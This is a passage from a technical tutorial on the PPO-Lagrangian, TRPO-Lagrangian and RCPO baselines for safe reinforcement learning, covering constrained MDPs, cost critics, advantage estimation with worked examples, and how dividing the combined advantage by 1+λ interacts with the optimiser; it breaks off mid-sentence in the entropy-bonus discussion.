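# PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and Reward-Constrained Policy Optimization: Building and Using the Standard On-Policy Baselines for Safe Reinforcement Learning

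## The problem these agents solve and the parts they are made of

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation) to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which marks behaviour the designer does not want, and aims for as much reward as possible while keeping the total cost under a limit. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and reward-constrained policy optimization (RCPO) all aim for this by penalizing the agent for each unit of cost and adjusting the size of the penalty during training.

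### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one task, a small robot on a flat plane, with one motor for turning and one for driving forwards and backwards, has to reach a goal circle. Each time it arrives, the goal moves somewhere else. The robot earns reward for moving toward the goal and for reaching it. Other circles on the ground are hazards. The robot can drive through them, so the quickest route may cross them, but every time step inside one adds a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, the layout changes at random between episodes, and the limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

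Ray and colleagues identify two problems with the obvious approach of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward at each unsafe step and then running an ordinary learning algorithm. First, a designer who wants at most 25 unsafe steps cannot work out before training which penalty will produce that number. Too small a penalty leaves the robot driving through hazards, and too large a one may stop it learning anything. Second, a penalty that produces a safe robot by the end of training does not guarantee safe behaviour during training.

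A fixed penalty that works on one task can fail on another. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots with the requirement that average motor torque stay below 25%, and tried the same few fixed penalty coefficients on each. A coefficient of 0.1 brought the hopping robot down to 15.7%, but left the swimming robot at 32.8% and the humanoid at 28.5%, both over the limit. With the same coefficient, the running robot HalfCheetah met the limit, but its reward fell from 2,989.5 with no penalty to −0.4. The coefficients tested jump from 0.00001 to 0.1 and then to 100, so a finer search would probably have found usable values for some of these robots. But the designer would have to repeat that search for every robot, which is the work they were hoping to avoid.

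Tuning a fixed multiplier still takes extra training runs. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) swept eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. In CarGoal, a goal-reaching task with a wheeled robot, none of the eight met the paper's rule for preserving return, so the paper used the smallest, whose return came closest.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a penalty coefficient is hard to choose because it sets an exchange rate between the objective and the constraint, and only indirectly determines the level the constraint ends up at. In one of their examples, a bisection search needed seven full training runs to find an acceptable coefficient for a neural network that had to lose half its parameters. They consider a penalty better than a hard limit when a quantity is a mild preference with no natural threshold. A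 task with hazard zones and a stated allowance does have a threshold, so a hard limit describes it better.

### The constrained problem and the price of cost

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task like the robot's. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, write $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$, and $\tau \sim \pi$ for an episode of length $T$ that the policy $\pi$ generates. The two quantities that matter are

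$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big].$$

The limit $d$ is the cost budget, 25 in the robot's case. A policy is feasible if $J_C(\pi) \le d$, and the problem is to find the feasible policy with the most reward:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Because $J_C$ is an average over episodes, a policy that avoids hazards entirely in three of every four episodes and spends 100 steps in a hazard in the fourth has a cost of exactly 25 and counts as feasible. Stricter versions limit the probability of a bad episode or the average cost of the worst ones, but the three methods here, in their usual form, constrain only the expectation. The agent also gains nothing by reducing its cost from 25 to 10. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements usually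 have a threshold below which further reductions do not make a system meaningfully safer.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines the same problem with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1, so that a cost $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much. The Safety Gym version adds up costs without discounting. If a robot's 25 unsafe steps are spread evenly across 1,000 steps, its undiscounted cost is 25, but its discounted cost is only about 2.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Comparing the discounted sum with a limit of 25 therefore makes the limit roughly ten times too loose.

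The Lagrangian turns the constrained problem into one without a constraint by bringing in a multiplier $\lambda$ that can never go below zero:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much reward one unit of cost cancels. At $\lambda = 0.2$, five steps in a hazard cancel one unit of reward. Suppose the robot has three ways to behave, with invented numbers for each. The last three columns give the value of the whole expression at three values of $\lambda$.

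| Behaviour | Return | Episode cost | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the hazards | 24 | 60 | 24 | 17 | 3 |
| Short detour | 18 | 25 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Wide detour | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 20 |

With a penalty coefficient of 0, the robot drives straight through the hazards. At 0.2 it takes the short detour, which is the right behaviour because it earns the most return of those that stay within the budget. At 0.6 it takes the wide detour and gives up ten units of return for more safety than the budget requires. Any coefficient between about 0.17 and 0.5 gives the right behaviour. If we double every reward and leave the rest of the task unchanged, including the budget of 25, the range becomes 0.34 to 1.0, and a coefficient of 0.2 sends the robot through the hazards again.

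The inner minimum makes the expression equivalent to the constrained problem. The straight route is 35 over the cost budget, so raising $\lambda$ lowers its value without limit, and the outer maximum never picks it. For the wide detour the bracket is negative, so the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$, where the value is the plain return of 8. For the short detour the bracket is zero, so the value is 18 for every $\lambda$. The outer maximum therefore picks the short detour. Instead of carrying out the minimisation in full, the training algorithm raises $\lambda$ slightly when measured cost is over budget and lowers it slightly when cost is under. The formulation is also used well outside robotics. For example, *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark of power-grid control tasks, states the same max-min problem for its PPO-Lagrangian baselines.

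Tessler and colleagues write the two operations in the opposite order, with the minimum over $\lambda$ outside. In general the order matters. Ramirez and colleagues give a one-variable example, minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while $\sin x$ stays under a limit. No fixed coefficient recovers the answer, because every choice gives a solution at one end of the interval or the other. Constrained decision processes are not convex either, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a general class of policies, solving the problem with multipliers gives the same optimal value as solving it directly. This holds approximately for policies with a rich enough parametrisation, such as large neural networks. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that constrained learning is no harder than unconstrained learning, apart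 from finding the right multiplier.

The case against fixed penalties in reinforcement learning is therefore mainly practical. A correct penalty coefficient exists in principle, but nobody knows it beforehand. Even the correct coefficient may not determine the policy. If the short detour is removed from the table, the best feasible policy mixes the two remaining routes, going straight through in about 36% of episodes, for an average cost of 25 and a return of about 13.8. At a coefficient of about 0.29, both routes score the same, and so does every mixture of them, feasible or not. At any other coefficient, the agent does best to use only one of the routes.

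### On-policy data, advantages and the two updates

PPO (proximal policy optimization) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization) are both on-policy, meaning they learn only from data the current policy has collected. The agent runs its policy for a batch of steps, and the algorithm estimates from the batch which actions turned out well, updates the policy, and discards the batch. Ray and colleagues point out that this is a drawback for safety, because an agent with no memory of old data has to keep having unsafe experiences to keep learning about them.

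The advantage measures whether an action turned out well. Let $V(s)$ be the expected total future reward from state $s$ under the policy, and $Q(s,a)$ the same total if the agent first takes action $a$. The advantage is the difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. It is positive when the action is better than what the policy does in that state on average, and the update makes such actions more likely. The cost advantage is defined the same way, with cost in place of reward, so it is positive when the action is more dangerous than usual.

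No one can observe these values, so the algorithm trains a network, the critic, to predict $V$ and builds an estimate from its predictions. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, start from the one-step residual

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which compares what the critic predicted with what one more step revealed. For a cost critic that predicted 3 units of future cost, a step into a hazard (cost 1) that leads to a state with a prediction of 4 gives $1 + 0.99 \times 4 - 3 = 1.96$, so the action looks bad. Generalised advantage estimation adds up the residuals from step $t$ onward with shrinking weights:

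$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma \lambda_{\text{GAE}})^l \, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, though the shared letter causes confusion in code. At $\lambda_{\text{GAE}} = 0$, only the first residual remains, so the estimate has little noise but inherits all of the critic's errors. At $\lambda_{\text{GAE}} = 1$, the sum reduces to the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, minus $V(s_t)$. The critic's errors then no longer bias the update, but the estimate is much noisier. The discount $\gamma$ adds its own bias, even with a perfect critic, because it gives distant consequences less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda_{\text{GAE}} = 0.97$, the defaults in OpenAI's teaching code for TRPO, a residual 50 steps ahead has about 13% of the weight of an immediate one. A turn that leads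 into a hazard 50 steps later therefore receives little blame unless the critic has already learned to predict the hazard.

With advantages in hand, the remaining danger is too large a step. The batch describes the old policy, and a new policy far from it will visit states the batch hardly covers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, deal with this by capping the gain from changing any one action's probability. Let $q_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)$ be the ratio of the new probability of the action taken to the old one, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. PPO maximises the batch average, written $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$, of a clipped term:

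$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(q_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(q_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

With the usual $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops increasing once the probability of an action with a positive advantage has risen by 20%, or that of an action with a negative advantage has dropped by 20%. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, it still falls when the ratio moves the wrong way, so the gradient can correct the mistake. Clipping removes the incentive for a large change but does not prevent one. The policy is trained with several passes of gradient ascent over the batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, this version averaged 0.82. The same objective without the clip averaged −0.39 because it ended far worse than random on one task.

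TRPO came earlier and limits the change in the policy directly. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) maximises the unclipped average of $q_t(\theta)\hat A_t$ subject to a bound on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The theory behind TRPO suggested a penalty on the divergence, but the coefficient it recommended made the steps tiny. Schulman and colleagues later added that no single coefficient works well across problems, or even throughout one training run. Fixed safety penalties have the same problem, but here it arises inside the optimiser.

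The step follows from two approximations, which OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a page of its teaching material, sets out. Write $x$ for the change in the parameters. Close to the current parameters $\theta_k$ the objective is roughly linear, $g^\top x$, and the divergence roughly quadratic, $\tfrac12 x^\top H x$. The best direction under a quadratic limit is $H^{-1}g$. Going $s$ times that far uses up $\tfrac12 s^2 g^\top H^{-1} g$ of the allowance, and setting this equal to the limit $\delta$ gives $s$ and with it the update:

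$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1} g}}\; H^{-1} g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the objective with respect to the parameters at $\theta_k$, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average divergence at the same point, $H^{-1}$ is its inverse, and $\top$ marks a transpose. The limit $\delta$ is typically 0.01 to 0.05. It is unrelated to the residual $\delta_t$. Doubling every advantage doubles $g$ but leaves the step unchanged, because the square root halves.

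The matrix $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter. The Safety Gym policy networks have two hidden layers of 256 units, and the weights between those layers alone would give $H$ more than four billion entries. TRPO avoids building $H$ by solving $Hx = g$ with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of $H$ with vectors. These products take little compute. Because the approximations can be inaccurate, TRPO then tests the proposed step on the batch and shrinks it until the actual divergence is within $\delta$ and the objective has improved.

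### Where the methods came from

The constrained Markov decision process is older than deep learning, and Altman's 1999 book is the usual reference. When the state space is finite and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming solves the problem exactly. To learn from samples, Borkar in 2005 and Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan in 2012 used Lagrange multipliers, and a 2015 method by Chow and colleagues took gradient steps on the policy while learning the multiplier. All three algorithms in this report descend from these primal-dual methods.

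Constrained Policy Optimization followed in 2017. It adds the cost limit to TRPO's update and solves for the best step that satisfies both that limit and the trust region. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far cost can exceed the budget after any one update. The bound is loose: at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$ it allows an excess of about 1,400 times the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. RCPO came in 2018. On 21 November 2019 OpenAI published the Safety Gym paper, in which Ray and colleagues combined the Lagrangian method with PPO and TRPO under their current names, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. They found that both kept cost near the budget far more reliably than Constrained Policy Optimization did.

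PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian train separate critics for reward and cost. They differ only in how they limit each policy update, which PPO-Lagrangian does by clipping and TRPO-Lagrangian by bounding the divergence between the old and new policies. RCPO trains a single critic on the reward minus the cost weighted by the Lagrange multiplier.

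## Collecting a batch and training separate reward and cost critics

Each training iteration of PPO-Lagrangian or TRPO-Lagrangian begins with the current policy acting in the environment for a fixed number of steps. For every step, OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, stores the observation, the action, the reward, the cost, the reward critic's prediction, the cost critic's prediction, and the log-probability of the action under the policy. The policy update uses the log-probability to compute the ratio between the action's new and old probabilities. Ordinary PPO stores the same items except the cost and the cost critic's prediction.

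The program also totals the cost of each episode and records the total when the episode finishes, because the multiplier update compares the costs of finished episodes with the budget. Safety Gym returns the cost separately from the reward, in the `info` dictionary, which ordinary PPO code ignores.

### What the cost critic predicts

The cost critic is a network that takes an observation and predicts the discounted cost still to come:

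$$V_C(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big].$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward critic $V_R$ in the same way, with rewards in place of costs.

RCPO's single critic would also work, but its predictions go out of date whenever $\lambda$ changes. Take a state with 10 units of future reward and 3 units of future cost. The single critic should predict 9.4 at $\lambda = 0.2$ and 8.2 at $\lambda = 0.6$, even if the robot's behavior hasn't changed. With separate critics, the reward critic should predict 10 and the cost critic 3 at any $\lambda$.

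The cost critic's average prediction is also a useful check on training. If a robot's average episode cost is right at the budget of 25, the prediction should be near the discounted equivalent, about 2.5. OmniSafe logs this average next to the episode costs. If episodes cost 50 and the average prediction stays at 0.1, the critic has not learned to predict costs.

Generalised advantage estimation turns the two critics' predictions into residuals, $\delta^R$ and $\delta^C$, and then into advantages, $\hat A^R$ and $\hat A^C$. In principle, reward and cost can each have their own discount and smoothing parameter $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$, but libraries are less flexible. OmniSafe has two smoothing parameters, but its buffer code applies one discount to both signals. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in OmniSafe's documentation, lists a separate cost discount among the settings, but using one for these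 advantages requires changing the code. FSRL, another open-source library, has one discount and one smoothing parameter for both signals.

### Five steps worked by hand

Suppose the robot clips a hazard on step 3 and the batch ends after step 5, while the robot is still driving. The discount and both smoothing parameters are 0.9, so each residual counts 0.81 times as much as the one before it. The rewards, costs and predictions below are invented.

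| Step | Reward | Cost | $V_R$ | $V_C$ | $\delta^R$ | $\delta^C$ | $\hat A^R$ | $\hat A^C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.24 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| (next state) | | | 5 | 0.2 | | | | |

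We first compute the residuals. On step 3 the cost residual is $1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 - 0.8 = 0.56$, and the reward residual is $0.6 + 0.9 \times 5 - 4 = 1.1$. We then compute the advantages backwards from the last step, because each one equals its step's residual plus 0.81 times the next step's advantage. The cost advantage is −0.02 on step 5, $-0.22 + 0.81 \times (-0.02) = -0.24$ on step 4, and $0.56 + 0.81 \times (-0.236) = 0.37$ on step 3. The earlier steps follow the same way.

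Step 2 has the highest cost advantage, even though the robot had not yet touched the hazard. By step 3 the cost critic already predicted 0.8 units of cost, so it had accounted for part of the cost of touching the hazard. Steps 1 to 3 also have positive reward advantages, because cutting through the hazard brought the robot closer to the goal and raised $V_R$ from 4 to 5. The reward and cost advantages therefore push the policy in opposite directions on these three actions, and the size of the multiplier determines which has the larger effect.

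A lower cost-smoothing parameter concentrates the cost advantage on the unsafe step. When the parameter is 0, the cost advantages equal the residuals, so step 1 gets 0.04 and step 3 gets 0.56. When it is 1, step 1 gets 0.43 and step 3 gets 0.35.

By default, OmniSafe computes a critic's training target by adding the advantage to the critic's old prediction. For the cost critic on step 3, the target is $0.8 + 0.37 = 1.17$. Gradient descent then reduces the squared difference between predictions and targets, separately for the reward and cost critics.

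### Where an episode stops

The robot was still driving when the batch ended, so the last row of the table uses the critics' predictions for the next state, 5 and 0.2, to estimate the rewards and costs that would have followed. This is called bootstrapping. If the code uses zeros instead, the reward residual on step 5 becomes $0.3 - 5 = -4.7$, and the reward advantage on step 3 drops from 0.97 to −1.98. The cost advantage on step 3 also falls, from 0.37 to 0.25, which makes the unsafe step look less unsafe.

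A final value of zero is correct only when no further reward or cost could follow, for instance because the robot has fallen over and the task is finished. Safety Gym episodes stop at a time limit, when more reward and cost could still follow, but the environment reports the stop with a single "done" flag. Code that treats this flag as a real ending wrongly uses zero once per episode. The robot's sensors include no clock, so the critics receive low targets for states late in an episode and normal targets for similar-looking states earlier on, and their losses stay high.

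OmniSafe uses a newer interface with separate flags for real endings and time limits. It sets the final values to zero only after a real ending, and bootstraps from both critics after a time limit or at the end of the batch. The environment resets itself as soon as an episode finishes, so the observation it returns already belongs to the next episode. OmniSafe therefore bootstraps from the old episode's final observation, which it reads from a separate field.

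### Separate networks or two heads on one network

The main libraries use separate networks for the reward and cost critics, rather than one network with a shared body and two outputs. OmniSafe also gives the cost critic its own Adam optimiser. FSRL, which builds one critic network for the reward and one for each cost, updates them all and the policy with a single Adam optimiser. Sharing the optimiser does little harm because the networks have no weights in common and Adam scales each weight's step by that weight's own recent gradients. However, if the user turns on clipping of the total gradient, which FSRL leaves off by default, a large cost loss can shrink the policy's step.

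With a shared body, the reward and cost losses update the same weights, and the loss with the larger scale dominates. A blog post, *Optimizer Architecture in Stable-Baselines3 for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examines this for a popular library whose PPO uses one optimiser for everything. On PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, with a cost limit of 25, five million steps and five seeds, it reports a large improvement from raising the cost critic's learning rate from 0.0003, the rate used for the rest of the network, to 0.001. The post did not test two fully separate networks on these tasks, so it does not establish how much of the original problem came from sharing. Its results do suggest that the cost critic's learning rate is an extra setting to tune when using a shared body.

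Sharing a network body makes most sense when the body needs a lot of compute, as with camera images. Safety Gym observations are short lists of sensor readings and the networks are small, so a second network adds little compute.

### When almost every cost is zero

At the budget of 25, a robot gets a cost of 0 on 975 of 1,000 steps. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which adapts TRPO to hard safety constraints, notes that in the Goal and Push tasks the cost appears only when the robot touches a hazard, so most updates carry little information about near misses. The cost critic's targets are small for most states and jump shortly before a hazard. A network that outputs the same small number for every state has a modest average error, and it may keep doing so for a long time during training.

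The on-policy methods have some protection against such a critic, because the measured cost goes directly into the residual. Even if $V_C$ is zero everywhere, actions shortly before a hazard get a positive cost advantage. This advantage shrinks with distance from the hazard. With a discount of 0.99 and smoothing of 0.95, an action ten steps before the hazard gets 54% of the weight, so the robot can learn to swerve late but gets little help in choosing a different route.

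Methods that learn only from predicted costs can fail when the model misses a real cost. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions, a safe one with no reward and an unsafe one with a reward of 1 and a real cost of 1. If the learned model predicts zero cost for both, the policy prefers the unsafe action whatever the multiplier is. Measured costs keep raising the multiplier, but this has no effect because the predicted cost it multiplies is zero. PPO-Lagrangian has a similar problem whenever a batch contains no unsafe step.

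One remedy is to spread the cost over more steps. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) proves that moving an episode's cost from its final failure to the earlier steps that led there leaves the Lagrangian and the best policy unchanged, as long as the total stays the same. The critic can then learn from costs at many steps instead of one. The paper uses fixed datasets, so a benefit for on-policy training is plausible but not shown.

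Changing the total cost is riskier. *AutoCost* (2023) charged the agent for every step that brought it closer to the nearest hazard. Constrained Policy Optimization soon reached zero violations under this cost but earned less reward. A budget of 25 also no longer means 25 unsafe steps when the cost measures distance. Ray and colleagues kept the plain 0/1 cost and left out the learned failure predictor that Achiam and colleagues used in 2017 to shape the cost.

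Training several cost critics can also help show how reliable their predictions are. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) keeps the usual two critics and adds five more cost critics, each trained on a random 80% of the samples. Where the five predictions differ, they depend heavily on which samples were used for training, and the policy receives an extra penalty. Across 175 runs on five tasks, no competing method had both a higher return and a lower average cost in its worst episodes. However, the tests used a cost designed to spike occasionally, which suits the method. The five critics can also make similar predictions that are all wrong.

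Negative predictions are another warning sign, since a sum of non-negative costs cannot fall below zero. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a SAC-Lagrangian cost critic that drifted to about −800 when the possible range was 0 to 100, while the return collapsed. SAC-Lagrangian reuses old data and trains the policy to minimise the critic's output directly, which pushes the policy toward actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The paper fixed the problem by preventing the critic's output from going below zero. Such a drift is much less likely in PPO-Lagrangian, because its cost critic does not take the action as input and the policy does not train through it, but a clearly negative average prediction still means something is wrong with the targets.

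### How many episodes to put in a batch

Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps per batch, or 30 complete episodes, for the Point and Car robots, and 60,000 steps for the four-legged Doggo. Larger batches mean fewer updates for the same amount of training, so the Point robot gets only 333 updates in 10 million steps. OmniSafe's documentation uses 20,000 steps in its example. FSRL collects whole episodes instead of a fixed number of steps, by default 20 per batch in its version of Constrained Policy Optimization.

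The number of complete episodes matters because the multiplier update uses their average cost, and episode costs vary a lot. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, explain that one violation tends to lead to more, as when a robot that has hit an obstacle is still next to it, so a few episodes have very high costs. For the earlier policy that just meets the budget, with a cost of 100 in one of every four episodes and zero in the rest, the measured average has a standard error of about 8 over 30 episodes and about 19 over five. With only five episodes, there is also a 24% chance that all of them have zero cost and the policy looks perfectly safe.

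Running many environments in parallel can leave a batch with no complete episodes. If 40 copies of the environment share a batch of 30,000 steps, each runs for only 750 steps and never reaches the 1,000-step time limit. OmniSafe resets every environment at the start of each batch and discards the running cost totals of unfinished episodes, so the multiplier would never receive a new measurement. The training data would also never include steps after the 750th. OmniSafe prints a warning when the end of a batch cuts an episode off. If the warning gives a length of 1,000 steps, it is harmless, because the episode had just reached its time limit.

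A per-step budget doesn't require complete episodes. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains humanoid and flying robots in many parallel environments, limits the mean cost per step for its PPO-Lagrangian baseline. A limit of 0.025 per step is equivalent to 25 per episode if every episode lasts 1,000 steps, but not if episodes can end early. For example, a humanoid that falls after 200 steps with a total cost of 10 is well within the per-episode limit, but its mean cost of 0.05 per step is twice the per-step limit.

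### Keeping the inputs in range

Ray and colleagues designed Safety Gym's observations to stay mostly between −1 and 1, but found that some components still took large values and suggested shifting and scaling them. Large inputs are a particular problem for their tanh networks because tanh barely changes once its input is a few units from zero, so the critics respond very little to differences among large inputs. The usual solution is to subtract a running mean from each observation component and divide by a running standard deviation. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for another library of safe RL baselines, reports that this consistently gave better results, while normalising rewards helped on some tasks and not on others. The running statistics are part of the policy, and a saved policy that runs without them will receive inputs scaled differently from those in training.

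Normalising costs needs more care, because a critic trained on normalised costs no longer predicts in units of unsafe steps. The user cannot compare its output with the expected 2.5, or episode totals of normalised costs with a budget of 25. OmniSafe computes episode totals from the original costs even when normalisation is on.

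## Combining the advantages, dividing by 1+λ and updating the policy

The batch now holds a reward advantage and a cost advantage for every step, but PPO and TRPO use only one advantage per step. The Lagrangian determines how to combine the two.

### One advantage from two

The policy gradient theorem, the basic result behind both algorithms, gives the direction in which to move the policy's parameters $\theta$ to increase the expected return:

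$$\nabla_\theta J_R(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\, A^R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The same formula with $A^C$ gives the direction that increases expected cost. The multiplier is a fixed number during a policy update, so the gradient of the Lagrangian is

$$\nabla_\theta\big[J_R - \lambda (J_C - d)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\big(A^R - \lambda A^C\big)\Big].$$

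The budget $d$ drops out of the policy gradient because it does not depend on the policy. A robot with an average cost of 26 and one with an average cost of 60 receive the same penalty per unit of cost if $\lambda$ is the same. The budget affects the policy only through the updates to $\lambda$.

The advantages are computed from discounted costs, but the budget limits undiscounted episode cost, so the policy gradient is for a slightly different cost from the one the budget limits. The multiplier corrects the overall cost level because it is updated from undiscounted episode costs.

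At the old policy, the ratio $q_t$ that PPO and TRPO use has the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Multiplying $q_t$ by the merged advantage therefore starts the update in the direction above, and working PPO code needs very little change. In OmniSafe, the PPO-Lagrangian class inherits from the ordinary PPO class, adds the multiplier update, and replaces the function that returns the advantage with

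$$\hat A = \frac{\hat A^R - \lambda \hat A^C}{1+\lambda} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\hat A^R + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\big(-\hat A^C\big).$$

The two weights are never negative and sum to 1. The combined advantage is therefore a weighted average of the reward advantage and the negative of the cost advantage, and it always lies between them. Take an action with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.5:

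| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | Undivided | Divided by 1+λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −49 | −0.49 |

Both versions change sign at $\lambda = 2$, because dividing by the positive number $1+\lambda$ doesn't affect the sign. As $\lambda$ grows, the undivided value decreases without limit, while the divided value approaches −0.5.

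The five steps worked by hand in the last section show how the multiplier changes the balance between reward and cost. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined advantages of steps 1 to 3, where the robot approaches and clips the hazard, are 0.30, 0.38 and 0.52, so the update makes all three actions more likely. At $\lambda = 2$ they are −0.04, −0.02 and 0.08. The update now makes the approach less likely but still makes the step into the hazard slightly more likely, because the cost critic had already predicted most of that cost. At $\lambda = 4$ all three are negative, and step 4, where the robot drives away from the hazard, has the highest combined advantage, 0.16.

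### What the division changes

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that, without the division, a large $\lambda$ can make a single update change the policy's parameters too much and destabilise learning. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ leaves the best policy for a given $\lambda$ unchanged, because it multiplies the whole objective by a positive constant. How much it affects training depends on the optimiser.

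With plain gradient ascent, the step is the learning rate times the gradient, so dividing the objective by $1+\lambda$ is the same as dividing the learning rate by $1+\lambda$. At $\lambda = 100$, steps without the division are 101 times as long.

With TRPO, the division has no effect. Doubling every advantage leaves the step unchanged, and so does multiplying them by any other positive constant $c$. The matrix $H$ comes from the divergence between policies and does not involve the advantages, so

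$$\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{(cg)^\top H^{-1}(cg)}}\;H^{-1}(cg) = \frac{1}{c}\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1}g}}\;\,c\,H^{-1}g = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g.$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ doesn't change the TRPO step. For example, suppose the policy has two parameters. Let $H$ have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, let $g = (4, 2)$ and let $\delta = 0.01$. Then $H^{-1}g = (1, 2)$, the scaling factor is $\sqrt{0.02/8} = 0.05$, and the step is $(0.05, 0.1)$. Without the division, the gradient at $\lambda = 4$ is five times larger, $(20, 10)$. Then $H^{-1}g = (5, 10)$, the scaling factor is $\sqrt{0.02/200} = 0.01$, and the step is again $(0.05, 0.1)$.

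Adam, the usual optimiser for PPO, falls between these cases. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so a constant factor cancels, apart from the effect of a tiny number added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. With a steady $\lambda$, PPO-Lagrangian should therefore train almost identically with or without the division by $1+\lambda$, if nothing else in the loss depends on the scale.

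The factor does not cancel while $\lambda$ is changing. With its usual settings, Adam averages the gradient over roughly the last 10 minibatches and the squared gradient over roughly the last 1,000. If a jump in $\lambda$ makes the gradient ten times larger after a long steady period, the first average catches up almost at once but the second lags. Adam's steps grow to about five times their normal length within 20 minibatches and are still about three times too long after 100. If the gradient instead shrinks tenfold, the steps shrink to about a tenth of their normal length and are still only about a sixth of it after 1,000 minibatches. Without the division, the policy tends to take overly large steps when the multiplier rises sharply and to learn slowly after it falls. Dividing removes most of this change in scale.

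Gradient-norm clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, also depends on scale. With a limit of 0.5, a reward gradient of length 0.3 and a cost gradient of length 0.4, the divided gradient is never clipped, because it is a weighted average of the two and its length cannot exceed 0.4. The undivided gradient at $\lambda = 4$ can reach a length of $0.3 + 4 \times 0.4 = 1.9$, and clipping cuts it to about a quarter of that length. FSRL applies one limit to the policy and the critics together, so a long policy gradient would shorten the critics' steps too.

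The entropy bonus needs the most care. Many PPO implementations add $\beta$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, to keep the agent exploring. If the code divides the advantages and then adds the bonus, it maximises

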